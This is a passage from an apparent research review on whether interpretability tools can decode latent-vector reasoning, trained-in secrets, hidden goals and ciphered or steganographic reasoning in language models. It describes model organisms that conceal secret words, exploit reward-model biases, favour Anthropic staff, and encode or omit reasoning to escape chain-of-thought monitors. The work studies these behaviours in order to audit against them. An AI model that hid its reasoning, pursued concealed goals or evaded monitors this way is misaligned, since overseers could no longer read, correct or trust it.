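Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that went through the same training stages but had no feedback. Its "thoughts" were learned placeholder tokens, the same for every puzzle. They also removed the thoughts from several versions of GPT-2 when the models answered. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal.

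| Model | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed | Logic | Logic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Placeholder tokens, no feedback | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |

Coconut hardly needed the vectors that supposedly carried out the search on the logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion by training models that could answer immediately, after reasoning in writing, or after reasoning in vectors. On both sets of logic puzzles, reasoning in vectors was at most 0.4 percentage points better than answering immediately. Training on written solutions probably produced the benefit that earlier work had credited to the vectors.

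Arithmetic is different, but the fall in accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% without vectors probably exaggerates the difference. By the end of its training, Coconut always had vectors, so answering without them was unfamiliar, and 7.7% is less than half of what GPT-2 scores when trained to answer immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's three-way models were trained to answer both with and without vectors. In those models, vectors improved arithmetic accuracy by at most 5.9 points over answering immediately and sometimes slightly reduced it.

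Readable intermediate results also did not indicate how useful the vectors were. The logit lens recovered more of the expected results from the placeholder model than from CODI, although CODI solved far more problems.

A removal test can also miss a vector's role, because a model may use the vector when it is there but reach its answer another way when it is missing. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran each model on one problem, inserted the vectors from another, and measured how far the output moved toward the other problem's answer. Inserting the full set of vectors strongly moved the outputs of Coconut and CODI on arithmetic but had no effect on logic puzzles. The arithmetic vectors evidently carry information that the models can use.

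### Experiments that disturb the vectors

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the vectors are mostly placeholders. In one experiment, they swapped the reasoning between MMLU multiple-choice questions. With written reasoning, the swap changed 53% to 75% of the answers, and accuracy for Llama 3 8B fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With vectors, it changed 8% to 23% of the answers, and Llama's accuracy stayed at 61%.

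They also gave the models harmful requests and shifted the reasoning in a direction that a probe associated with harmless requests. For Llama 3 8B, shifting the written reasoning had the intended effect on the output in 50% of cases, and shifting the vectors did in 5%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 11.9% and 9.6%.

These results fit the others better than the paper's conclusion might suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on logic puzzles of the kind that Coconut can solve without its vectors, then tested them on general knowledge, which often requires recall more than multi-step reasoning. Training therefore put little pressure on the models to rely on the vectors. The experiment shows that a latent-reasoning model can give answers that don't depend on its latent reasoning, but not that it always does.

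Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested how much each of the six vectors matters by setting them to zero one at a time. This changed roughly 10% to 20% of the answers on GSM8K, or more, in several of their models, but mostly fewer than 10% on common-sense questions. The middle vectors often mattered most, and answers changed less in models built on stronger base models.

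They then measured how changing one step affected each later step. In written reasoning, the change mostly affected the next step. In vector reasoning, the effect often skipped the next step and reached later ones, and in Coconut it frequently went directly from an early vector to the last. Someone who reads the decoded vectors from left to right, as in Carmen's table, may therefore see a sequence of steps that the computation didn't follow.

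Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which covers models of up to 8 billion parameters. They report that a simple linear map can convert the vectors into something close to the activations of a model that writes out its steps. Small edits to an early vector, designed to favor a particular answer, changed 21.5% to 24.1% of answers, while removing all the vectors changed only 10.7%.

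These results support a weaker claim than Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the vectors hold faithful, steerable plans. About nine in ten answers stayed the same without any vectors, and an edit designed to raise the probability of an answer can succeed regardless of what the vector meant before. When they moved a whole set of vectors from one problem to another, 2.5% of the answers changed, compared with 95% when they moved written reasoning.

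Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, do not decode the vectors at all. They treat the six vectors *z*₁ to *z*₆ as points on a path and compare the lengths of successive moves:

*λ* = log( ‖*z*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ‖ / ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖ ).

If one move has length 4 and the next has length 2, *λ* is log 0.5, or about −0.7, and the path is settling down. A positive *λ* means the moves are getting longer. In versions of GPT-2, CODI's path settled, while Coconut's jumped at about the third step and spread out. The researchers suggest that Coconut is exploring several solutions at that point, but acknowledge that confirming this would need causal tests. The control experiments on logic puzzles are a reason for caution, since a pattern there also looked like search. Aswal and colleagues did find that vectors with little effect on the answer tended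 to change little from step to step.

### Why these models may be unusually easy to read

Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions, which for GSM8K were often bare equations, so we should expect their vectors to hold some trace of the numbers in those equations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models with a weaker connection to language, such as those that learn latent reasoning during their initial training on general text.

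Model size may also matter, even within this narrow range. When the researchers switched from GPT-2 to the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the share of solutions that their second method could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed by at most 8 points for CODI. The Llama-based Coconut model scored 35.7% on arithmetic, compared with 30.1% for a Llama model that answers immediately, so its vectors may simply have contained less reasoning to find.

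Some developers try to design models whose reasoning can be read back. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train one model both to reason its way to an answer in vectors and to translate those vectors into written steps. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces continuous vectors with a fixed set of learned symbols and trains a separate decoder to translate them. According to that paper, the decoder recovers the mathematics but sometimes writes "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper calls such errors inconsequential. That is fair for a math problem, but a wrong name may matter to a monitor that needs to know whose account a model was planning to access.

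A decoder trained to produce the expected steps might infer them from the question rather than from the vectors, so the best test would be problems on which the model makes mistakes.

### Looped models and Astra

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, run the same layers several times per token. They can still write a chain of thought, but *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that extra loops can do much of the reasoning that would otherwise be written out. If a model loops four times per token, a reader sees the outcome of only every fourth state, and ordinary training on text doesn't specify what the three in between should contain. The paper suggests that this lack of guidance could make such reasoning hard to learn. Reasoning done in loops would also lack the written steps that made Coconut and CODI easy to check.

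Most public models that reason in vectors are small because training them takes so much computation. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes these models as fragile and hard to train, and cites a report that training a recurrent model can take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size. Recent work has reduced the amount of training needed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a way to train a looped model from scratch on 310 billion tokens, compared with 7.7 trillion for Ouro, an earlier looped model. Using the same computation per answer, a looped model with 37% as many parameters came close to an ordinary model of 3.9 billion parameters on reasoning and reading comprehension, but it took 1.4 times as much computation to train. Earlier designs ran 4, 16 or more than 30 loops, but *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) settled on two for large-scale training because each further loop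 improved the model much less.

The largest model said to use the technique is OpenAI's Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that the model uses recurrent depth and would therefore reveal less of its thinking. The report relied on an anonymous source, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

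Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the report. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reports that OpenAI also says it is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. In 2025 Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urges developers to consider how their design decisions affect how well written reasoning can be monitored. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of the argument had signed the paper.

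Pachocki's figure gives the maximum number of consecutive steps Astra can take before it writes a token, but it doesn't measure how much reasoning Astra does in those steps. Astra's estimated time horizon without written reasoning has risen sharply, which suggests that it now does much more reasoning in them, whether because of looping, better training or both. The published decoding experiments on Coconut and CODI can't show whether Astra's unwritten reasoning is readable, because they used much smaller models that had learned from written reasoning steps.

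## Can the decoders find what a model has been trained to keep secret?

Unlike a model that reasons in vectors, a model with a secret can state it in words but has been trained not to. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to keep a particular secret. Because the researchers know the secret, they can keep it out of the transcript, so a decoder that names it can't have copied it from the text. Decoders have passed several tests of this kind, even on fine-tuned models that weren't used to train them. In broader comparisons, though, clever prompting has usually found more than decoders have.

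### Secret words

Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to work it out from example hints. Nine-tenths of the data is ordinary chat, which should keep the secret from dominating the activations.

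Karvonen and colleagues told a model, "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" and it gave a harmless reply. Their activation oracle scored 21% on secret words by reading activations on prompts like this one. In a related test, Llama 3.3 70B received encoded instructions and followed them without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

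In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the four NLAs that Anthropic released. They made 12 secret-keeping models by fine-tuning each NLA's target model to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", and left the NLAs unchanged. The hidden word appeared in the readouts at 14% to 27% of token positions, although it occurred in only 3 of the 384 transcripts.

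The strongest evidence comes from positions where all three versions of a model had processed the same text. This was the case for every token before the reply, because the user's request for the secret contained none of the three words.

| Target model | Own word, all positions | Own word, identical text | Another version's word, identical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
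| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

Text inversion can't explain these results, because the same text led to three different words. General knowledge can't explain them either, because the verbalizer wasn't involved in the fine-tuning and so never learned which word to expect. The word was also readable before the model began to answer. For Llama, the NLA named it at 21% of positions in the request and 15% of positions in the reply.

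An auditor who didn't already suspect a secret might still miss it. At one token of a request to Gemma-3-12B, the readout described a quiz with moon trivia for the "moon" version, word associations for "ship" for the "ship" version, and a word game about snow, ice and weather for the "snow" version. These excerpts contain the secret but don't identify it as a secret, and they look much like the many invented details in ordinary readouts.

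The results are also good evidence that a decoder can keep working after someone fine-tunes its target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who usually start their NLAs from early versions of a Claude model, had seen signs of this but had not studied it carefully. However, Torrielli and colleagues changed their models only by adding a small set of weights, and a long training run might alter the activations much more.

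### Which layer and which token to read

How well an oracle reads a secret word depends on which activations it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle did noticeably better with a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's reply, than with the activations of the whole prompt. For an oracle trained only on LatentQA questions, switching to the single activation raised the score from 4.4% to 21.6%. Using the full training mixture instead raised the score by about as much when the oracle received the whole prompt's activations.

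*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the same pattern for NLAs on versions of Qwen3-8B with secret words. The readouts named the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. This is a problem for anyone who wants to save money by averaging many activations and reading them all at once. For a window of *w* tokens, the average is

*h̄* = (1/*w*) · (*h*₁/‖*h*₁‖ + … + *h*_w/‖*h*_w‖).

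Averaging a window of 16 activations when only one contains the word reduces the word's contribution to a sixteenth. A feature present in all 16 keeps its full strength, while details that differ from token to token tend to cancel out. As expected, the NLA recovered fewer secret words as the window grew. Averaging did help in another test, where Qwen had made up a record and every token of the made-up passage carried traces of the invention. It stopped helping once the window became longer than the passage.

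Bazzani and Mossing recovered some of the loss by training an NLA partly on averages of 4 to 256 activations. That NLA was also better at finding secret words in single activations, though they can't explain why.

Reading only some of the tokens also saves money. Torrielli and colleagues ranked token positions by their place in the chat format, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or to the markers before the reply. Reading the top 5% of positions found a relevant readout in 96% as many secret-word transcripts as reading every position, compared with 59% for a random 5%. They derived the ranking from labeled transcripts with the same kind of secret, so it may not work as well for other kinds.

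The best layer to decode also varies. For six of the secret words ("snow", "ship", "moon", "jump", "smile" and "flag"), the NLA for Qwen3-8B named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, the only layer it was trained on. An NLA that received many layers at once did better on these words. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues also found fewer secrets three-quarters of the way through a model than halfway through.

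Researchers can discover all this because they know the secret and can try every setting until the decoder outputs it. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't do that. Karvonen and colleagues suggest giving the oracle every activation when nobody knows which ones to use. This was the worse choice for secret words but the better one in most of their other tests.

### A model with a hidden goal

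Discovering a goal takes more than naming a word. Marks and colleagues trained their version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in two stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, on reward models, which are the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, including a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

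Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find out what was wrong with this model. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew these biases were a documented phenomenon, not just notice the chocolate. Naming the Oxford paper, for instance, would have been enough.

Agents with an NLA did this without access to the model's training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its quirks, ran the NLA over the response, and found readouts that described the behavior as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea connecting them.

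The NLA was trained on generic text that did not include the Oxford documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, which had been trained on them. The verbalizer could therefore have already had information about the Oxford paper in its weights and mentioned the paper whenever an activation had something to do with chocolate or doctors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge that the model already had. Whether that knowledge came from the activation or the verbalizer's weights may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the NLA decoded the goal from the model's activations. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate these two explanations, because an ordinary model has no such goal to find. The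 experiments on secret words avoid this problem because their verbalizers came from the original models.

The choice of layer also relied on earlier research, which had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the model. The successful NLA read that layer. Other NLAs were trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the depth used in Anthropic's main evaluations. Their output often mentioned particular biases but never the concept of reward-model bias. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would probably have picked the later layer and missed that concept.

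The researchers extended an existing grading rubric because it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, and two of them graded 22 reports by hand to calibrate it. The change is reasonable, but it favors the kind of evidence an NLA produces.

Whether an NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. Agents that could search all of it did better with an NLA than without one. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents, often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and the NLA did not improve their results. They also outperformed the agents with all the data, which assumed that the fault lay in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found in any of these setups. It mainly helped them connect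 a quirk they had already noticed to its cause.

### Comparisons with better prompting

A single model organism can't show how often a method works, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. The models cover 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Further training taught them not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

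An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. With nothing but ordinary conversation, it found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best tools worked entirely through text:

- **Text completion**, in which the model continues a passage without the usual chat format, reached 58.0%.
- **User sampling**, in which the model writes the user's next message, reached 53.2%.
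- **Prefilling**, in which the model must continue a reply that someone else has begun, reached 51.6%.

These figures depended on a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than conversation. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, and text alone was usually enough to reveal this. When such a model wrote the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the tools that use the model's internals helped the agent find this behavior.

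Those tools did help with document-trained models that had the weaker secrecy training, where five of the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. Activation oracles were among the strongest. When the model was hiding skepticism toward AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an oracle, but it succeeded in 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the five tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points.

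Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of this to the agent. An agent can ignore or misread good evidence from a tool, and noisy output can distract it from questions it would otherwise have asked. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use an oracle better. AuditBench did not test Anthropic's NLAs, which appeared a few months later.

The results on secret-keeping models are more favorable to decoders, since prompting beat the oracle only on the encoded instruction. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Cywiński and colleagues, compared methods of extracting the secrets. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the best method without access to internals was to have the model complete a user's message beginning "The secret is". This method resembles the user sampling that did well in AuditBench.

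### Separating insight from better questions

A decoder may seem to reveal a secret that a good question would also have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test to control for this. They trained 720 versions of the small model Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule. Each case lists ten facts, and the rule depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might break a safety policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

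A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different facts, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

Let *D* be the ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the given information, then

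0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I* measures how much the tool reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has everything else. If the explanation already reveals the rule, *I* is zero and the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the tool can add at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked as well as or better than every tool. When they gave no explanation or a misleading one, tools based on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each fact would affect the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a method that traces the model's circuits gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the outputs of these tools mostly reflected which fact a token belonged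 to and what its value was, whether or not the rule used that fact. They did not test oracles or NLAs, but in other tests those decoders have also described what was in a prompt and missed what had caused the answer.

Pando's control also suggests a stricter test for the hidden-goal audit. An agent with an NLA should have to outperform one with AuditBench's best prompting tools, because those tools reveal much that ordinary conversation misses.

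### Are artificial secrets easier to find?

Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. Mixing ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data, as Cywiński and colleagues did, reduces these traces but may not remove them. A trait that emerges gradually from ordinary training might be spread more widely and harder to isolate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that realistic training changes a model in many ways, so an auditor would have to pick out the important change from many harmless ones.

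The secrets in these experiments also tend to be represented in the model's activations when investigators can easily look for them. A model trained for a guessing game plausibly represents its secret word whenever someone asks for it. But a secret preference for certain users may not show up in the activations until such a user appears. In AuditBench, the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, which could be why it did not help find the favoritism toward Anthropic's researchers.

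Another difference is that some artificial secrets are described in the model's training documents. The model with the hidden goal was trained on documents that described its behavior as exploiting the biases of reward models, and the NLA's readouts used the same concept. A model that learned to exploit its scoring program by trial and error might have no such concept for a decoder to put into words. AuditBench offers some support for this concern. With the weaker secrecy training, tools that use a model's internals improved results on models trained on documents about their behavior, but made almost no difference on models trained on examples of it.

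Natural secrets could also be easier to read in some respects, for example if a model relied on them in many different situations. Researchers can't test this directly, because when nobody trained a belief into the model, they have no known answer to check the decoder's output against. Even among artificial secrets, success depends heavily on how the model was trained. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, a bigger difference than the best tool made.

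## Can the decoders read reasoning that a model writes in a code?

A model could write its reasoning in a form that people can't follow, such as an obvious cipher or ordinary-looking sentences with a second meaning. Researchers have used the logit lens to recover the gist of reasoning in a simple cipher, under conditions that made this easy. There is much less evidence about hidden second meanings, partly because models are still bad at reasoning that way. If a model leaves something out of its text, such as a secret it was trained to keep or what drove its answer, there is no coded text to decode.

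### Reasoning in a letter cipher

ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying the cipher a second time restores the original word.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in the ROT-13 cipher and answer in English. They collected the model's responses to real users' prompts, converted the reasoning to ROT-13, and fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples. They asked it 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died, and it answered 72% correctly. Its enciphered reasoning named the right person for 73.5% of the questions and the right state for 83.7%, allowing for small misspellings.

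Suppose this model is about to write "Cnevf". That isn't a normal word, so the model writes it in fragments, perhaps "C", "nev" and "f". Just before "C", the logit lens should show "Paris" in the later middle layers, because the model has chosen the word but not yet enciphered it. The last layers then turn "Paris" into "C". Fang and Marks found this pattern across whole transcripts. The lens gave the English word the highest probability at about layer 58 of 80. At layer 40 it returned mostly unrelated fragments, with an occasional "Roosevelt" or "capital".

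To rebuild the reasoning, the researchers listed the lens's top token at every position, dropped repeated words, and had a small model, Llama 8B, turn this "corrupted" transcript into a readable paragraph. Llama 70B graded the paragraph's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Paragraphs rebuilt from layer 58 got much higher grades than those from layer 40, and keeping only the tokens with high scores raised the grades significantly further.

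The procedure itself doesn't use the cipher's key. But Fang and Marks found that layer 58 worked best by comparing the lens's output with the true translation, so an auditor without the key would need another way to choose a layer.

### Errors in the rebuilt text

Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as substantial. But a similarity grade doesn't measure how many individual statements are right, and their examples contain several kinds of error. For a question about the first American woman in space, the rebuilt text correctly gives Sally Ride's birth year as 1951, but that year appears in neither the model's reasoning nor the lens's output. Llama 8B presumably added it from general knowledge. The rebuilt text also gives her birthplace as Sacramento, which the model had mentioned only as California's capital.

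In another transcript, the model reasoned that the capital was "Albany, not New York City". The lens returned "Albany longer York City itself", which omits the "not".

A third question was about the US secretary of state in 2009. The model's written reasoning named only Hillary Clinton, but the lens showed the fragment "Cond" four times near the beginning. Llama 8B turned this into a passage about Condoleezza Rice, who held the office until January of that year. The fragment could be noise, or the model may have considered Rice without writing her name. In that case, the lens picked up unwritten reasoning and the grader treated it as a mistake.

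### Why this cipher was an easy case

The training examples were the model's own English reasoning with the letters changed. The simplest way for the model to produce such text is to keep reasoning in English and encipher each word in its last layers, which leaves the English words in the middle layers, where the lens can detect them. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their light form of fine-tuning may have favored this solution. They expect that a code that arose naturally would probably come from reinforcement learning and might not correspond to English so neatly.

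Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They recorded the model's activation for a name in plain English, such as "Sally Ride", and compared it with the activations during the enciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked where the model was writing about that person in cipher, most clearly at around layer 20. The model evidently represented the plain and enciphered names in much the same way. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) also found evidence that language models internally decode enciphered text they read, though this only slightly improved their performance on the paper's tasks.

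ROT-13 also matches each coded word to exactly one English word, which suits a lens that can show only single tokens. If a model developed a shorthand in which one symbol stood for a whole plan, there might be no single token for the lens to show.

Anyone who recognizes ROT-13 can reverse it perfectly without a decoder. A decoder would be more useful for a code that monitors don't know, but models seem to find such codes hard to reason in. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested up to ten models on math problems in each of 28 ciphers. Even the strongest models struggled with the less common ciphers, although they could reason accurately in ROT-13. Models could often translate a cipher into English accurately but still did much worse at math when they had to reason in it. Extra fine-tuning improved their performance only slowly. They did better in ciphers that were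 common in their pretraining data, so the ciphers they could use well were mostly ones that a monitor would also know.

### Measuring a hidden meaning

In steganographic reasoning, the text looks harmless, so a supervisor may not know there is anything to decode. Traditional detection methods compare a suspicious text with samples of normal text, but this doesn't work well for a chain of thought because nobody has a collection of reasoning known to be free of hidden meanings.

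Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define steganography by who can make use of the text. The "receiver" is the agent that can read the hidden meaning, which here is the model itself when it uses its own reasoning. The "sentinel" is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text *Z*. If *U* is the best score each can reach, such as its accuracy, then the text's value to the receiver is

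*I*(receiver) = *U*(receiver, with *Z*) − *U*(receiver, without *Z*),

and the sentinel's value is defined in the same way. The steganographic gap is *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel), and dividing it by *I*(receiver) gives the normalized gap:

1 − *I*(sentinel) / *I*(receiver).

A text is steganographic if the gap is positive.

In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of coin flips with four code words, such as "Sun" for heads. Reading its own reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same text raised accuracy by about 4 points for a version that had learned no code words. The normalized gap, which is 1 minus the other version's gain divided by the model's own, was 0.92. A version that had learned two of the four words gained 37 points, so the gap was about 0.29.

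The gap depends on the sentinel, so text that is steganographic to one sentinel can be clear to another. When Anwar and colleagues made sentinels think for longer, the sentinels worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. The gap also depends on the task. ROT-13 doesn't change digits, so a sentinel could still use enciphered reasoning to answer math questions, but it couldn't tell whether the reasoning contained a remark about being evaluated.

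This definition usefully ignores odd wording that doesn't affect what anyone can do. But a gap can also appear because the sentinel is less capable, so a gap does not prove that the model meant to hide anything. Auditors also have to choose a task that the hidden information would help with. If a model hid a plan to copy itself and the auditors tested only its arithmetic, they might measure no gap.

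### How well can models reason this way?

Steganographic reasoning combines the ability to hide a message in innocent-looking text with the ability to work through a problem in a form that people can't read. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that models learn each ability fairly easily but have great trouble using both at once.

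Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to hide a sequence of yes-or-no values in its answers to unrelated questions. When the prompt supplied the values, the model learned to hide them almost perfectly in about a hundred steps. When it had to work out each value from the one before, it hid only 69% correctly after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, six models trained on correct examples. Several never learned steganographic reasoning, in which a model works out the values it hides, within the limits of the experiment. Those that did learn it needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as they had needed to learn to hide given values.

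Models did much better on one task whose answers contained many arbitrary choices. Given only instructions and examples in its prompt, GPT-5.5 kept track of a hidden value through 24 steps and got the final result right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The eight other models tested this way failed.

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. Their results suggest that part of the reason may be that models find it difficult, but it may not stay difficult. They did not use their strongest training methods on the most capable models, and within each kind of experiment only the more capable model succeeded.

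### What the activations would have to contain

A decoder can reveal a hidden meaning only if the model is using it. Schulz and colleagues tested this by changing one hidden value in a model's answer and letting the model continue. Several of the models that had learned the skill carried the error forward, which suggests that they were reading the hidden values back. The unsuccessful models usually got the first few values right and then guessed, probably because they had computed those few internally before writing them down. In that case the model isn't using the hidden text to reason, and a decoder would have to find the internal reasoning instead.

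The decoder must also read an activation that contains the meaning. When the model in the coin experiment reaches "Sun", it has to recover "heads" in some form before it can work out the effect of the next flip. Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because a single forward pass has to recover the last value, update it, encode the new one and continue the innocent-looking text. If they are right, "heads" may be readable at only a few layers of a few tokens.

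Even then, the decoder has to recognize it. If the model represents a hidden "heads" the same way as the ordinary word, the logit lens could show it, as it showed "Paris". The model could also track the coin with a direction that means only "the opposite of where it started", which matches no single English word. An NLA might be able to put that into a sentence. But the activation at "Sun" probably also represents the sun, and an NLA that gets its reward by describing the surrounding text could write about the weather and leave out the coin.

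Researchers could use the steganographic gap to test decoders on this problem by giving the sentinel the readouts along with the text. If the readouts raised the sentinel's gain in the coin experiment from 4 points to 40, the normalized gap would fall from 0.92 to about 0.23. Readouts from an unrelated transcript would serve as a control.

Probes offer a more limited check. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) uses them on models fine-tuned to take a secret from the prompt and hide it in their output. Defenders who know the encoding scheme can train 32 probes per layer, one for each bit of the secret. Otherwise, they can train a probe to predict a numerical summary of the secret from the activations at all 32 output tokens. Both methods require many examples with known secrets. The bit-by-bit probes were also generally worse at detecting secrets after full fine-tuning, which can change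 all of a model's weights.

A supervisor may not need activations, because rewording the text can also defeat a code. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best encoding schemes to 3 bits of information per kilobyte of text. This destroys the message without revealing it. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the steganographic gap without changing the receiver's answers. On the coin task, it nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning useful to the sentinel too. A decoder that reads activations should have to outperform this kind of translation, which uses only the text. However, the paraphraser was trained on a task with known answers, which an auditor facing an unknown code would not have.

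### When the model leaves the reasoning out

In the moons example, a model could hide the teacher's influence without a code by writing a few sentences about planets and never mentioning the teacher. In comments on LessWrong, Guo points out that such omissions are easy when a model doesn't need its written reasoning to reach the answer. When the model does need that reasoning, leaving out an important step tends to make the answer worse, and only then would it have much reason to use a code. If models can do more and more reasoning without writing it down, as Astra's estimated time horizon suggests, they will be able to leave things out on more tasks.

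*Monitoring Monitorability* finds that the written reasoning of the strongest models is generally, though not perfectly, good enough for monitoring, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. But *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks on which the chain of thought omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behavior. Human reviewers and strong language models with carefully optimized prompts often did no better than chance on these tasks by reading the chain of thought, so the tasks are a good test of whether other methods can find what is missing.

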